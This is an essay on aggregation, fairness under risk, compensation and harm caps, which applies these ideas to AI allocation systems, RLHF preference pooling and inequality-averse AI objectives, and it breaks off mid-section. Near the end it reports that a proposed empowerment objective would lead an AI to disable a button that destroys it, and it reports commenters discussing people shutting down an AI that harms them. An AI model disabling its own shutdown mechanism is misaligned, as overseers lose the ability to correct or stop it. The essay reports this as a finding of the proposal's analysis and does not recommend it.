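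3. You walk down a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery, which has as many tickets as there are buttons. At the end, a random draw picks one ticket, and anyone who holds it dies.

Pressing any one button seems just like the first case, so you should press each of them. But pressing them all cures all the headaches and makes it certain that one person dies, which you should refuse to do in the second case.

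Wu shows that the conflict doesn't depend on risk. Suppose you hold that 20 arms outweigh a life, that 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and that no number of fingers outweighs a life. You then have three choices about whom to save:

| Day | You save | You could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Over the three days you save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

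Wu defends limited aggregation by denying that a series of permissible choices must produce a permissible result. Most of us already reject a similar principle. You should endure one extra second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but morality doesn't require you to endure decades of pain, even if you face the choice one second at a time. This comparison is less helpful to a planner, who makes no personal sacrifice and so can't use one to excuse saving half as many people. Wu also gives an example without sacrifice. Someone who finds tea and coffee hard to compare may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, then coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have given them the same two drinks and two dollars. Even so, a planner who can foresee all three choices has a strong reason to consider them together.

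Horton has also argued that limited aggregation faces a separate dilemma, which Hart (2025) disputes in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

The dispute over adding up matters most when a plan slightly improves the chances of enormous numbers of people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies it to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to improving the very far future. She reports a conservative estimate of 100 trillion or more expected future people, so even a minute improvement in each person's prospects adds up to a huge expected gain.

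In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund research on AI security. The research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to five in ten million, and the catastrophe would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, so the expected-total rule favours it.

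From the ex ante perspective, each patient has a complaint about almost certain death, and each of the 100 million about a one-in-two-million risk. Curran argues that such tiny risks aren't relevant to the patients' complaints. If you saw a child choking on the other side of a road, you would have to cross and help, despite a very small risk that a car would kill you. By Voorhoeve's test, Arthur must then ignore the tiny risks, however many people face them, and treat the ten patients.

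Ex post contractualists who discount uncertain harms must also treat the patients. In a catastrophe everyone shares the same fate, so the research has only a one in two million chance of saving anybody. If the 100 million risks were instead independent, about 50 people would die for lack of the research, and the ex post view would favour it because it counts deaths in full. Curran concludes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

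Her argument depends on how much a project can change the probability of a disaster, not on how likely the disaster was to begin with. She thinks we can rarely change the far future with much certainty. But if a measure would greatly reduce a large risk, each person it would protect would have a strong complaint against neglecting it.

The ex ante part of the argument also applies to ordinary public safety. If better road signs cut the separate risk of death for each of 100 million people by one in two million, they would save about 50 lives, yet Arthur would again have to choose the ten patients. We could avoid this by treating any risk of death as relevant because death is so serious. Steuwer objects that we would then have to let trivial risks determine who lives. If we could save only one of two people, and one of them needed an ambulance whose journey exposed others to a tiny risk of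 death, we would have to save the other person for that reason alone.

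## Does it matter that the losers are the majority, or that they could be compensated?

When we compare complaints one against one, nine losers have no stronger case than a single loser. A believer in majority rule may object that a plan which leaves nine people in ten worse off fails for that reason alone. But if everyone votes for whatever gives them more wellbeing, or more expected wellbeing when they don't yet know the plan's result, the outcome of a vote on the ten-person plan depends on when it is held.

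| Version | Vote beforehand | Vote afterwards | Median of people's expectations | Expected median of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named winner | 1 to 9 against | 1 to 9 against | 8 | 8 |
| Lottery | 10 to 0 in favour | 1 to 9 against | 27.2 | 8 |
| Shared fate | 10 to 0 in favour | 10 to 0 against, with a 90% chance | 27.2 | 27.2 |

Without the plan, the median is 10. Someone who judges by the median or by majority support must therefore still choose between judging ex ante and ex post, as an egalitarian must.

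### Counting heads

A majority vote is attractive mainly because it needs so little information. Each voter only has to know whether they would gain or lose, and nobody has to measure wellbeing or compare it between people. The median requires a measure of how well off people are, but one enormous gain can't move it far. The median is also often a better guide to what a typical person can expect, as in Peters's coin game, where the mean grows while the typical player gets poorer. When everyone's gains and losses are about the same size, the larger side also has the larger total, so counting votes is an easy substitute for adding up wellbeing.

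Majority voting works poorly when the stakes are very unequal. The other nine people would still outvote Person 1 if each of them lost a hundredth of a unit and Person 1 gained a million. They could also approve small gains for themselves that impose a large loss on one person. Suppose ten people have 10 units each, and a proposal gives nine of them 1 more unit and takes all 10 from the tenth. It passes by nine votes to one and raises the median from 10 to 11, although the total falls from 100 to 99.

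Sen's (1999) Nobel lecture lists questions of social choice theory, including when majority rule gives consistent decisions. Here its decisions can be inconsistent. If the ten people vote on the same proposal ten times, with a different person losing each time, it passes nine to one in every round. Each person gains 1 unit nine times and loses 10 units once, so everyone ends up with 9 units instead of the original 10 and would vote to go back to the beginning. A planner who follows the median would stop after the fourth round, when six people have 14 units and four have 3, because the fifth round would lower the median from 14 to 9.5.

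Counting losers also conflicts with most other reasons for caring about them, which usually favor spreading a loss over more people. Suppose a cost of 9 units must fall on a group in which everyone has 10. It can fall on one person, who is left with 1, or on nine people, who are left with 9 each. The first option has fewer losers, and a utilitarian is indifferent between the two. But a prioritarian with an ε of 2 thinks the first is nine times as bad, and a contractualist thinks it is worse because the largest individual complaint is 9 units instead of 1.

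### Could the winner make it up to the losers?

In the named-winner and lottery versions, the winner gains enough to make up everyone else's losses. Giving 2 units to each of the nine would take 18 units and leave the winner with 182. People can't hand over wellbeing itself, so we have to suppose that the units stand for something transferable, such as a good that is equally useful to everyone. Even if nine tenths of whatever the winner gave up were lost in the transfer, the winner could make up the nine's losses by giving up 180 units, and would still have 20.

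Economists have made this possibility into a general test. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that most twentieth-century economists gave up on measuring utility and comparing it between people. Without such comparisons, it was hard to say whether a policy was an improvement, because nearly every real policy has both gainers and losers. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is desirable if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws. The repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought economists as such had little to say about whether the landowners should actually receive anything, because that was a political question.

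When only one kind of good can be transferred, the gainers can compensate the losers if and only if the total rises. The Kaldor–Hicks test therefore approves the same plans as the expected-total rule and gives the nine losers no extra protection.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the compensation test can contradict itself when there are two or more goods. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) gives a simple case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Bob and Ann would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

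| | Bob has | Ann has |
|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| With the project | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

If the project goes ahead, Ann could give Bob one unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original 2 wheat, and she would be back to 1 cotton, so the project passes. But if the project were already in place and somebody proposed undoing it, Bob would get his 2 wheat back and could give one to Ann. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to 2 cotton, and Bob would have 1 wheat, the same as under the project. Undoing the project also passes, so by this test each situation is better than the other.

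Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and its reversal fails, which here rules out both changes. Paul Samuelson thought even this was too lenient, and in 1950 he proposed comparing every distribution that each situation makes possible. Analysts who add up how much people would pay for a change have a related problem. Feldman reports that Robin Boadway found an example in 1974 in which the total is positive both for a change and for its reversal. Later work showed that such cases are normal when relative prices change and people switch between goods.

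Just and colleagues reply that Scitovsky's reversals don't matter much in practice. Both situations in Coleman's example are wasteful. If the same land can grow either crop, Bob could replace one unit of wheat with cotton without any project, and Ann could make a similar switch after it. After these switches, neither change passes the test. Reversals require either a good that people buy less of as they get richer, or a change in technology that lets society produce more of some combinations of goods but less of others. They also disappear if the gainers actually compensate the losers. These are good reasons not to abandon cost–benefit analysis because of the reversals, but they don't help the losers. The ten-person case has only one good and no reversals, and the fact that the winner could have paid the nine people at 8 units doesn't make them any better off.

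### An enforceable promise

Suppose that before anyone knows the result, all ten people sign a contract that obliges the winner to give each of the others 2 units. The winner will end up with 182 and everyone else with 10. The total is still 272, so the expected-total rule still supports the plan. But nobody loses any longer, so the contractualist finds no loser with a complaint. At ε = 2 the EDE of the outcome is 11.04 instead of 8.85, and it is above 10 for every ε.

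Many planners would accept less than full compensation. The next table shows the smallest payments that would make the named-winner plan at least as good as leaving everyone at 10, or give it majority support.

| How the planner judges | Smallest payment |
|---|---|
| Expected total | none |
| Gini weights | 0.09 to each loser |
| Complaints, with harms counting 100 times as much as missed benefits | 0.11 to each loser |
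| Priority function with ε = 2 | 1.05 to each loser |
| Majority vote, or the median | slightly more than 2 to any five losers |
| Maximin | 2 to each loser |

The winner can secure a majority by compensating five of the losers, which takes little more than 10 units in total. The winner and those five make six votes out of ten, and the other four losers stay at 8.

The same payments make the lottery acceptable to planners who judge by results. An ex ante egalitarian supports the lottery with or without them, because each person's expected wellbeing is 27.2 either way. Even someone with Buchak's cautious risk function, who valued the original lottery at 9.92 and refused it, would value it at 11.72 with full compensation.

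A contract can't do the same for the shared-fate version, because in the bad state all ten people are at 8 and none has anything to spare. Only an insurer from outside the group could help.

Whether possible compensation matters depends on whether the winner has to pay it. After the draw, paying costs the winner 18 units and brings them nothing, so a selfish winner will refuse if allowed to. People who foresee this face the original lottery again. If they think the winner might pay, a planner with ε = 2 needs the probability of payment to be above 52% under the expected EDE rule and 58% under expected prioritarianism.

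Nobody could deposit the compensation in advance, because each person has only 10 units before the plan and the payments total 18. The people who run the plan would have to hold back the 18 units before handing over the prize. If compensation were left to a later vote, the nine people who could vote to recover their 2 units could also vote to take everything Person 1 has above 8, leaving Person 1 worse off than at the start. If Person 1 knew they would be the winner and expected such a vote, they would oppose the plan.

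The promise also leaves open how the group should divide its net gain of 172. Under full compensation, the winner keeps all of it. If the winner instead paid each of the others 19.2 units, everyone would have 27.2, the best division for anyone averse to inequality.

### Do people redistribute after a fair gamble?

If people thought that equal chances made an outcome fair, they would see no reason for a winner to share unless there had been a promise. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) tested whether people judge the fairness of risk-taking by opportunities beforehand or by outcomes, studying both participants with a stake in the result and impartial spectators. They describe the experiment as the first on this question, to their knowledge.

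Many participants looked only at opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution after the outcome was known. Many also distinguished inequalities due to luck from those due to choice. The findings were the same for stakeholders and spectators, so self-interest alone can't explain them.

The ten-person lottery is a case of pure luck, because everyone takes the same gamble and one person wins. Most of these participants would probably want the winner to share. They might judge differently if each person could have kept 10 units by staying out, because a gap between someone who stayed out and someone who gambled and lost would then reflect a choice. Many participants treated such gaps differently.

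This fits what Andreoni and colleagues found with lottery tickets, where people who had equalised the chances often wanted to equalise them again once they knew more. Neither result shows that people would refuse the lottery in advance. Someone can welcome a gamble with equal chances and still think the winner should share the prize.

### What do we owe the victims of a risk we were right to take?

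Ex ante contractualists have trouble explaining why compensation should go to the people who actually lose. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when debris from an aeroplane hits him. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured this way over a lifetime, so about ten will be injured. An ex ante contractualist permits the flights, because the risk to each person is tiny and a ban would deprive travellers of something valuable.

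Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. There are two ways to compensate:

- everyone who is injured receives $500,000, and the others receive nothing;
- everyone who lives under a flight path receives $0.50, and the injured receive nothing more.

Each scheme has an expected value of $0.50 per person and costs about $5 million in total. If complaints depend only on people's chances, Jeb has no complaint against the second scheme, and he should prefer it if the payment rises to $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already received his dollar.

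One correct reply is that people are cautious and would rather have full cover than its expected value, but this doesn't save the ex ante view. Suppose that wellbeing grows with the logarithm of money, that each person has $600,000, and that the injury is as bad as losing $500,000. Full cover is then worth about $1.08 to each person beforehand. A payment of $2 to everyone would be better for each of them, and Jeb would again get nothing for his arm. The payments would cost four times as much in total as full cover, but a contractualist cannot add up the small extra costs to the many people who pay for them.

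Another reply is that we have a duty to help injured people anyway. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he need be. But if it is generous enough to make up for the injury, an ex post contractualist can permit the flights too, since nobody is left with a serious complaint. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids fewer ordinary activities.

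Endörfer prefers the ex post view for this reason. On that view, we may impose the risk if we compensate whoever suffers the harm, provided that the payments are affordable and the conduct isn't objectionable in itself. The second condition rules out, for example, firing a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if the shooter would pay compensation. But no payment can make good a death. If the debris would kill Jeb, and no traveller would suffer anything comparable from a ban, the flights should stop, or at least avoid places where people live. Endörfer accepts this conclusion. Readers who reject it will have to permit some activities that they know will kill someone they can't compensate.

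### A cap on losses

A planner who can't arrange compensation could instead limit how much harm a change may do. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) show how to find the change with the highest average outcome among those that keep expected harm below a cap. They count a person as harmed if that person ends up worse off than they would have been under the existing policy. The cap can apply to the share of people who lose or to the average size of their losses.

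You can't tell from an average how many people lose. In an example from Mueller and Pearl that Scauda and colleagues discuss, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among women it saves 28% and kills nobody, while among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. Scauda and colleagues think women should clearly come first if there isn't enough of the treatment for everyone.

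A planner usually can't observe these figures, because nobody receives both treatments at once. A trial shows how many patients recover on each treatment, without showing which of them would have recovered on the other. Scauda and colleagues therefore apply the cap to the worst case that is consistent with the evidence. Two groups from their numerical illustration show how this works:

| | Recover on the old treatment | Recover on the best treatment | Gain | Most people the switch could harm | Gain ÷ possible harm |
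|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Group 2 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |

The switch could harm up to 15% of Group 1, all those who would have recovered without it, but at most 5% of Group 2, because only 5% of that group fail to recover on the new treatment. Under the cap, Group 2 has priority because it gains more for each person who might be harmed, whereas a planner who looked only at the average gain would switch Group 1 first.

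Suppose each group has 100 patients and the cap allows five people to lose. Switching all of Group 2 reaches the cap and brings 40 more recoveries. Under the same cap, the planner could switch only a third of Group 1, for about 17 more recoveries. With a cap of eleven, the planner would switch all of Group 2 and a random 40% of Group 1, for 60 more recoveries in total.

The ranking can be hard to estimate. Scauda and colleagues applied it to a breast cancer trial with 987 patients, purely as an illustration. In simulations with samples of the same size, their estimates identified only about half of the combinations of treatment and patient type that truly belonged in the top three or six.

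If we apply the same kind of cap to the ten people, all three versions of the plan count equally against it. The expected share of losers is 90% and the average expected loss is 1.8 units, whether or not the losers are known in advance and whether or not everyone loses together. A cap below these figures blocks the plan. In the first two versions, full compensation leaves no losers, so the plan passes under any cap.

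A cap on average losses doesn't stop a planner from concentrating them. One person who loses 9 units counts as much toward the cap as nine people who lose 1 each. If the cap were on the number of losers instead, that person would count only a ninth as much as the nine. Giving extra weight to severe losses would break an assumption behind the method's main result for choices between several treatments, which is that one loss of 2 units counts no more than two losses of 1. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that their cap doesn't protect every individual or subgroup.

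The result of applying the cap also depends on the starting point, as it did when we counted harms more heavily than missed benefits. If the cap allows no more than 20% of the ten people to lose, the planner can't adopt the plan, but would keep it if it were already in force.

A planner can also get around the cap by splitting a plan into steps, if each step is measured from the situation just before it. The ten-person plan could be carried out in five steps, each raising Person 1 by 38 units and lowering one or two of the others from 10 to 8. No step makes more than 20% of the group worse off, but together they produce the plan the cap was supposed to block.

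Measuring every change from one fixed starting point would prevent this, but the planner would then have to justify that starting point. Scauda and colleagues note that their cap protects the people a change would make worse off, who are not necessarily the worst off. In 1846 those people included the landowners, so a strict enough cap would have prevented the repeal of the Corn Laws.

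## How do AI systems that allocate among people settle the trade-off?

An official can weigh each case as it comes up, but the designer of an AI system that allocates organs, food or work has to write the rule beforehand or have the system learn it in training. If the rule gives any weight to equality, the designer must also choose between equality of people's chances and equality of their results. A designer can easily make this choice without noticing, because it depends on the order of two steps in a calculation.

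### Expectation first or aggregation first?

In reinforcement learning, a system uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards at once, and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns each one to a different user. A user's rewards over time add up to that user's return. The designer then needs a function, such as the EDE, to combine all users' returns into a single number. This step is called scalarisation.

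The returns are uncertain, so the designer also has to take expectations. There are two places to do so:

- **Scalarised expected returns (SER):** work out each person's expected return, then combine them.
- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR):** combine the returns in each possible outcome, then take the expected value.

For the ten-person lottery, with the EDE at ε = 2, the two orders give opposite verdicts:

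| | First step | Second step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER | each person's expected wellbeing is 27.2 | the EDE of ten people at 27.2 is 27.2 | accept |
| ESR | the EDE of every outcome is 8.85 | the expected value of those EDEs is 8.85 | reject |

Without the lottery, both give 10. SER is therefore the same as ex ante egalitarianism, and ESR is the same as the expected EDE rule. If the designer simply adds up wellbeing, the order makes no difference.

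Under ESR, it also matters whether the designer converts the sum of φ back into an EDE. Omitting this step replaces the expected EDE rule with expected prioritarianism, so the system will refuse the shared-fate plan too. The omission is harmless under SER, because the conversion would come last and wouldn't change the ranking.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has 1.5 times the expected return of another on both objectives but scores zero in every run. The survey favours SER, which scores the average outcome, if the system will use the policy many times and the returns accumulate. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) gives the same advice. For single outcomes, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024)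 recommends ESR, which scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. Its example is a treatment that may cure a patient but has side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average.

The advice about repeated use is a version of the long-run argument for expected value, which works only if the same people are affected each time. A hospital may apply one policy to thousands of patients, but most of them will need a kidney only once. Repetition makes the hospital's average results predictable, but it doesn't compensate the patients who lose out.

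In practice, convention may settle the trade-off. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), SER is the more common criterion in planning and reinforcement learning with several objectives, while ESR is more common in game theory. A designer who uses a standard method may therefore judge fairness by chances alone. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, however, uses ESR.

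*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third order, in which the system combines the rewards at every time step and then adds up the results. Suppose the ten people take turns at winning over ten rounds. Each ends with 200 + 9 × 8 = 272, compared with 100 if everyone stays at 10. The rota is better under both SER and ESR, because everyone ends up equal and much better off. But a system that scores each round separately gives the rota 10 × 8.85 = 88.5, less than 100, so it rejects the rota. Rejecting it might be reasonable if each round lasted decades, but not if it lasted a day.

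### A fair place for a shared facility

The order can also determine how much fairness a system can guarantee. In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study a system that asks people where they live, then chooses a location for a facility they will all use. The goal is to minimize the largest distance between any person and the facility.

Suppose Ann lives at −1 on a straight road and Bob lives at 1. The midpoint is 1 away from each of them, which is the best result available. But if the system always chooses the midpoint of the reported locations, Bob can get the facility at his own door by claiming to live at 3.

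Tossing a coin to choose between the two reported locations removes this temptation. If Bob lies, the facility ends up at −1 or 3, each 2 away from him. If he tells the truth, it is equally likely to be 0 or 2 away, so his expected distance is 1, as it is for Ann and anyone who lives between them.

The coin toss gives each person the same expected cost as the midpoint. But it always leaves one of the two people 2 away, so the expected largest cost is twice as high as with the midpoint. A rule that chooses the midpoint half the time and each end a quarter of the time reduces this to 1.5 times.

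Barak and Talgam-Cohen compare what a designer can guarantee under the two standards. The table shows the lowest worst-case ratio of a rule's cost to the best possible cost, among rules that let nobody lower their own expected cost by lying.

| Where people's locations can lie | Largest expected cost (ex ante) | Expected largest cost (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| On a plane | between 1.09 and 1.598 | between 1.605 and 2 |
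| In a space with very many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

Always putting the facility where one particular person wants it gives a ratio of 2. The "locations" could also be political positions, with a dimension for each issue that divides people. With only one or two such issues, a designer can guarantee more equality of chances than of results, but with very many, no honest lottery does much better by either standard than letting one person decide.

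### What happens when training pools people's preferences

Developers of language models often combine people's preferences without choosing a formula for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer pools their judgments and trains the model to produce the kind of response they preferred.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the questions in use resemble those in training. On these assumptions, each person's expected welfare under this pooling is the same as it would be if, for each question, the system randomly picked one of the people who labelled it and answered as that person would.

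Suppose the ten people in the named-winner version compare the plan with staying at 10, and each chooses whichever is better for them. Nine of the ten labels are against the plan, so the trained model adopts it 10% of the time. The expected total is 0.1 × 272 + 0.9 × 100 = 117.2, far below the 272 a utilitarian would get. Person 1's gain of 190 counts no more than anyone else's loss of 2, because a label records only which option a person chose, not how much they cared. People with little at stake may answer less consistently, which would give some indication of how strong their preferences are, but no one can do more than choose the same option every time.

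If the ten people instead label the lottery before the draw, they all favour it and the model always adopts it. The result of pooling labels, like the result of a vote, therefore depends on what the labellers know when they answer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person's preferences can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible total welfare. This happens when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. But the procedure gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

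### Maximising the total with a floor for everyone

Their alternative is to estimate each person's preferences separately and then choose openly how to combine them. They summarise a model by its "impact", a list of numbers that records how far its choices favour each feature on average. If ψ is the impact and θₙ lists how much person n cares about each feature, then

person n's welfare = θₙ · ψ,

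where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The zero point is a model that picks between the options at random.

This turns a hard problem into a standard one. Total welfare is now a straight-line function of ψ, and any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. The designer can therefore use linear programming to find the highest total, and can add conditions of the form

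θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

The floor bₙ is the lowest welfare the designer will accept for that person. If someone would otherwise fall below their floor, enforcing it has the same effect as giving that person extra weight in the total. Designers can set floors for groups as well as individuals. Raising one common floor as high as possible produces maximin.

In the named-winner version, the floor determines how often the model can adopt the plan. If the model adopts it with probability p, Person 1's expected gain over a random choice is 190 × (p − ½), and each of the others loses 2 × (p − ½). With a floor of zero for everybody, p must be exactly ½, because a higher p harms the other nine people and a lower one harms Person 1. With a floor half a unit below zero, the model can adopt the plan 75% of the time, and with a floor one unit below zero, it can always adopt it. A model that makes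 many different decisions usually has more room to adopt such plans, since people can make up on some decisions what they lose on others.

The floors apply to each person's average over all the decisions, so they constrain people's chances. Someone can stay above their floor and still lose badly in a particular case. Scauda and colleagues' cap instead limits how many people end up worse off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their framework with four sets of real choices, but show the effect of the floors on only one, in which 2,387 people compared responses from language models. Pooled training and maximizing total welfare both left some people worse off than random choice would have. The floors prevented this, but stricter floors reduced average welfare more, mostly because satisfying a small number of people's preferences lowered everyone else's welfare.

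For kidney allocation and food distribution, the main result concerns how much total welfare is lost by following a random person instead of maximising the total:

| Decisions | Loss of total welfare |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which language-model response is better | 26.0% |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an accident | 41.8% |

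The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney study, people compared pairs of patients who differed in features such as years spent waiting and years of life they would gain. The food data come from only 19 people involved with a food-rescue programme, who each made 45 comparisons. Treating utility as a weighted sum of features seems adequate for these cases, since models built this way predicted about 88% of the kidney choices and 80% of the food choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

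These figures measure the welfare of the people who answered the questions, not of the patients or the people who needed food. A respondent loses welfare when the system departs from their view of who should get the kidney. A floor would therefore keep respondents' moral opinions from being ignored, but it would not protect a patient who never gets a transplant. To protect patients, the designer would need to estimate how each decision affects them.

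### Should every kind of user gain?

A designer could require that the system benefit everybody. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) use "uplift" to mean that every type of user can expect to do better with the system than without it. If each of the ten people counts as a type, the lottery and the shared-fate version meet this standard, but the named-winner version does not.

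The uplift requirement is stricter than ex ante egalitarianism. At ε = 2, the plan narrowly passed the ex ante egalitarian test even when Person 1 had a 95% chance of winning. At those odds, the plan was a bad bet for the other nine people, and any one of them could block it under the uplift requirement.

Song and colleagues study systems that offer people a shortlist to choose from, where people sometimes choose wrongly. They prove that the system with the highest total welfare never randomises its shortlist, but that in some cases only a system with some randomness achieves uplift.

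Suppose a system shortlists two of ten films for viewers of three types, and each type would enjoy only one film, a different one for each type. Choosing from all ten, viewers pick their film 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If the shortlist includes their film, and their relative chances of picking each film stay the same, they pick it 86% of the time. If two of the types make up 80% of viewers, the system gets the highest overall success rate, 69%, by always listing those two types' films, but viewers of the third type then never find theirs. If it instead lists two of the three types' films at random, every type succeeds 57% of the time, which lowers the overall rate but is still better than the 40% they would manage alone.

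Besides randomising, a language model can help a minority by asking users what they want, as Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out in *When to Ask a Question*. In their model, two groups have opposite tastes, though individuals sometimes depart from their group's usual preference. The system loses a point for every question it asks and for every preference it guesses wrongly.

Suppose an AI system has to get ten preferences right for each user, 80% of users belong to the larger group, and each user has a 10% chance of differing from their group on any one preference. If the system guesses everything, it follows the larger group's tastes. If it asks one question first, its best guess follows the tastes of whichever group the answer suggests.

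| | Larger group's average score | Smaller group's average score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Ask one question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

A designer who maximises the average would leave the question out, because doing so raises the average by 0.02, but a designer with even a slight aversion to inequality between the groups would ask it. Park and colleagues find more generally that greater aversion to inequality means asking more questions. The loss in the average won't always be this small, but designers should look for such options before they conclude that they must choose between the average and equality.

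### An objective that limits trade-offs between people

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds inequality aversion into the AI system's goal. The paper proposes that the system should protect people's power, defined as their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system doesn't need to know which goals people actually have.

A person who can be sure of attaining whichever one of N goals they choose has a power of log₂ N bits, so a choice between eight goals is worth 3 bits. Less reliable goals count for less. With the setting they suggest, ten goals that a person has only a 50% chance of attaining count as 2.5. The power of a whole group at one moment is

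P = −log₂ (the sum of everyone's N^(−ξ)),

where ξ is above zero and measures aversion to inequality. This ranks outcomes in the same way as Atkinson's formula applied to N, with ε = 1 + ξ. The objective therefore always has an ε above 1, where one person's gain can add only a limited amount.

Heitzig and Potham want this limit. Suppose ξ = 3 and a person who could choose between two goals is left with only one. Their N^(−3) rises from 1/8 to 1, which adds 7/8 to the sum. Anyone else who starts with two goals can lower the sum by less than 1/8, however powerful they become, so even seven such people could not make up for the first person's loss. Heitzig and Potham defend this strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights.

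We can apply the objective to the ten-person case by reading the figures as numbers of goals. At ξ = 1, the named-winner plan reduces P from 0 to about −0.18, so the system rejects it. For plans with uncertain results, the objective combines people's power at each moment, then combines moments, and then takes a risk-averse expectation. If we consider only one moment after the draw and set the two remaining parameters to 1, this is expected prioritarianism with ε = 2, and the system rejects all three versions. Over a longer period, chances also count, because a person's power before the draw depends on how likely they are to attain their goals.

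The proposal is still theoretical, since Heitzig and Potham analyse only simple models and leave tests to later work. In these models, the system would ask people to confirm commands that might be mistakes, and would usually share resources equally. Its objective is to protect everyone's options, but for most parameter settings it would remove one of them by disabling a button that destroys the system, because destroying the system would permanently take away the power it gives people.

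### Could an equality term make an AI do what everyone opposes?

All ten people would choose the shared-fate plan, so a system that refuses it goes against what they all want. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that this is a reason to keep equality out of an AI's objective altogether. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

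The AI takes the place of the planner in Harsanyi's theorem, so if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and respects unanimity, it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. (The essay requires the AI to respect unanimity only when everyone strictly prefers one option, so it also has to assume that at least one such case exists.)

If a designer adds a separate term for equality, the AI no longer maximises a sum of people's utilities. If it still satisfies the axioms, it will prefer an option that everyone considers worse in some possible choice. The essay accepts that equality is good, but only because people dislike risk, and their utilities already reflect that dislike.

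For example, an AI that uses the expected EDE rule with ε = 2 refuses the ten-person lottery. Changing ε may move the conflict to other plans, but won't remove it unless ε is zero.

One reply, from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, is that people may all want the lottery because they don't know who will win. This matters especially for an AI that knows more than the people it serves. If the AI can predict the draw, it is choosing whether to help one particular person at the expense of nine others. In the comments on the essay, a defender of the theorem suggests that the AI could respect what people would want if they had its probabilities. An AI that can predict the winner could then refuse the lottery without going against a unanimous wish.

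The change doesn't help if the draw is truly random, because the AI then has no better probabilities than anyone else, and all ten people still want the lottery. The designer must decide whether the nine losers' later objections should count. A defender of Harsanyi can say they shouldn't, because people who knowingly take a good bet often regret it when they lose. People's ignorance also doesn't justify refusing the shared-fate plan, so a designer who wants an equality term has a reason to prefer the expected EDE rule to expected prioritarianism.

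Another option is to stop requiring the AI to satisfy the axioms. One commenter imagines two people, one of whom wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other into staples. Without the AI, each has a 30% chance of getting their way. If the AI must not make either of them worse off in expectation, it can't choose paperclips or staples outright, but it can toss a coin. It would have to prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results, which the independence axiom forbids. This is the same as Diamond's objection. A designer who accepts that objection can use SER, but must also accept SER's conflict with statewise dominance.

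The commenters also discuss whether people would cooperate with an AI that might harm them. One suggests that the AI could leave some people worse off as long as nobody can predict who, since everybody then gains in expectation. Another answers that people would have a reason to study the design, and to try to shut the project down if they found they would lose.

### What language models do when they allocate

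Language models can also allocate without an explicit formula. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 of them did so. Each model assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 recipients, all smaller language models of varying ability. There were 63 simulations of 50 tasks each. Each simulation lasted roughly 100 rounds because the allocator could reassign failed tasks.

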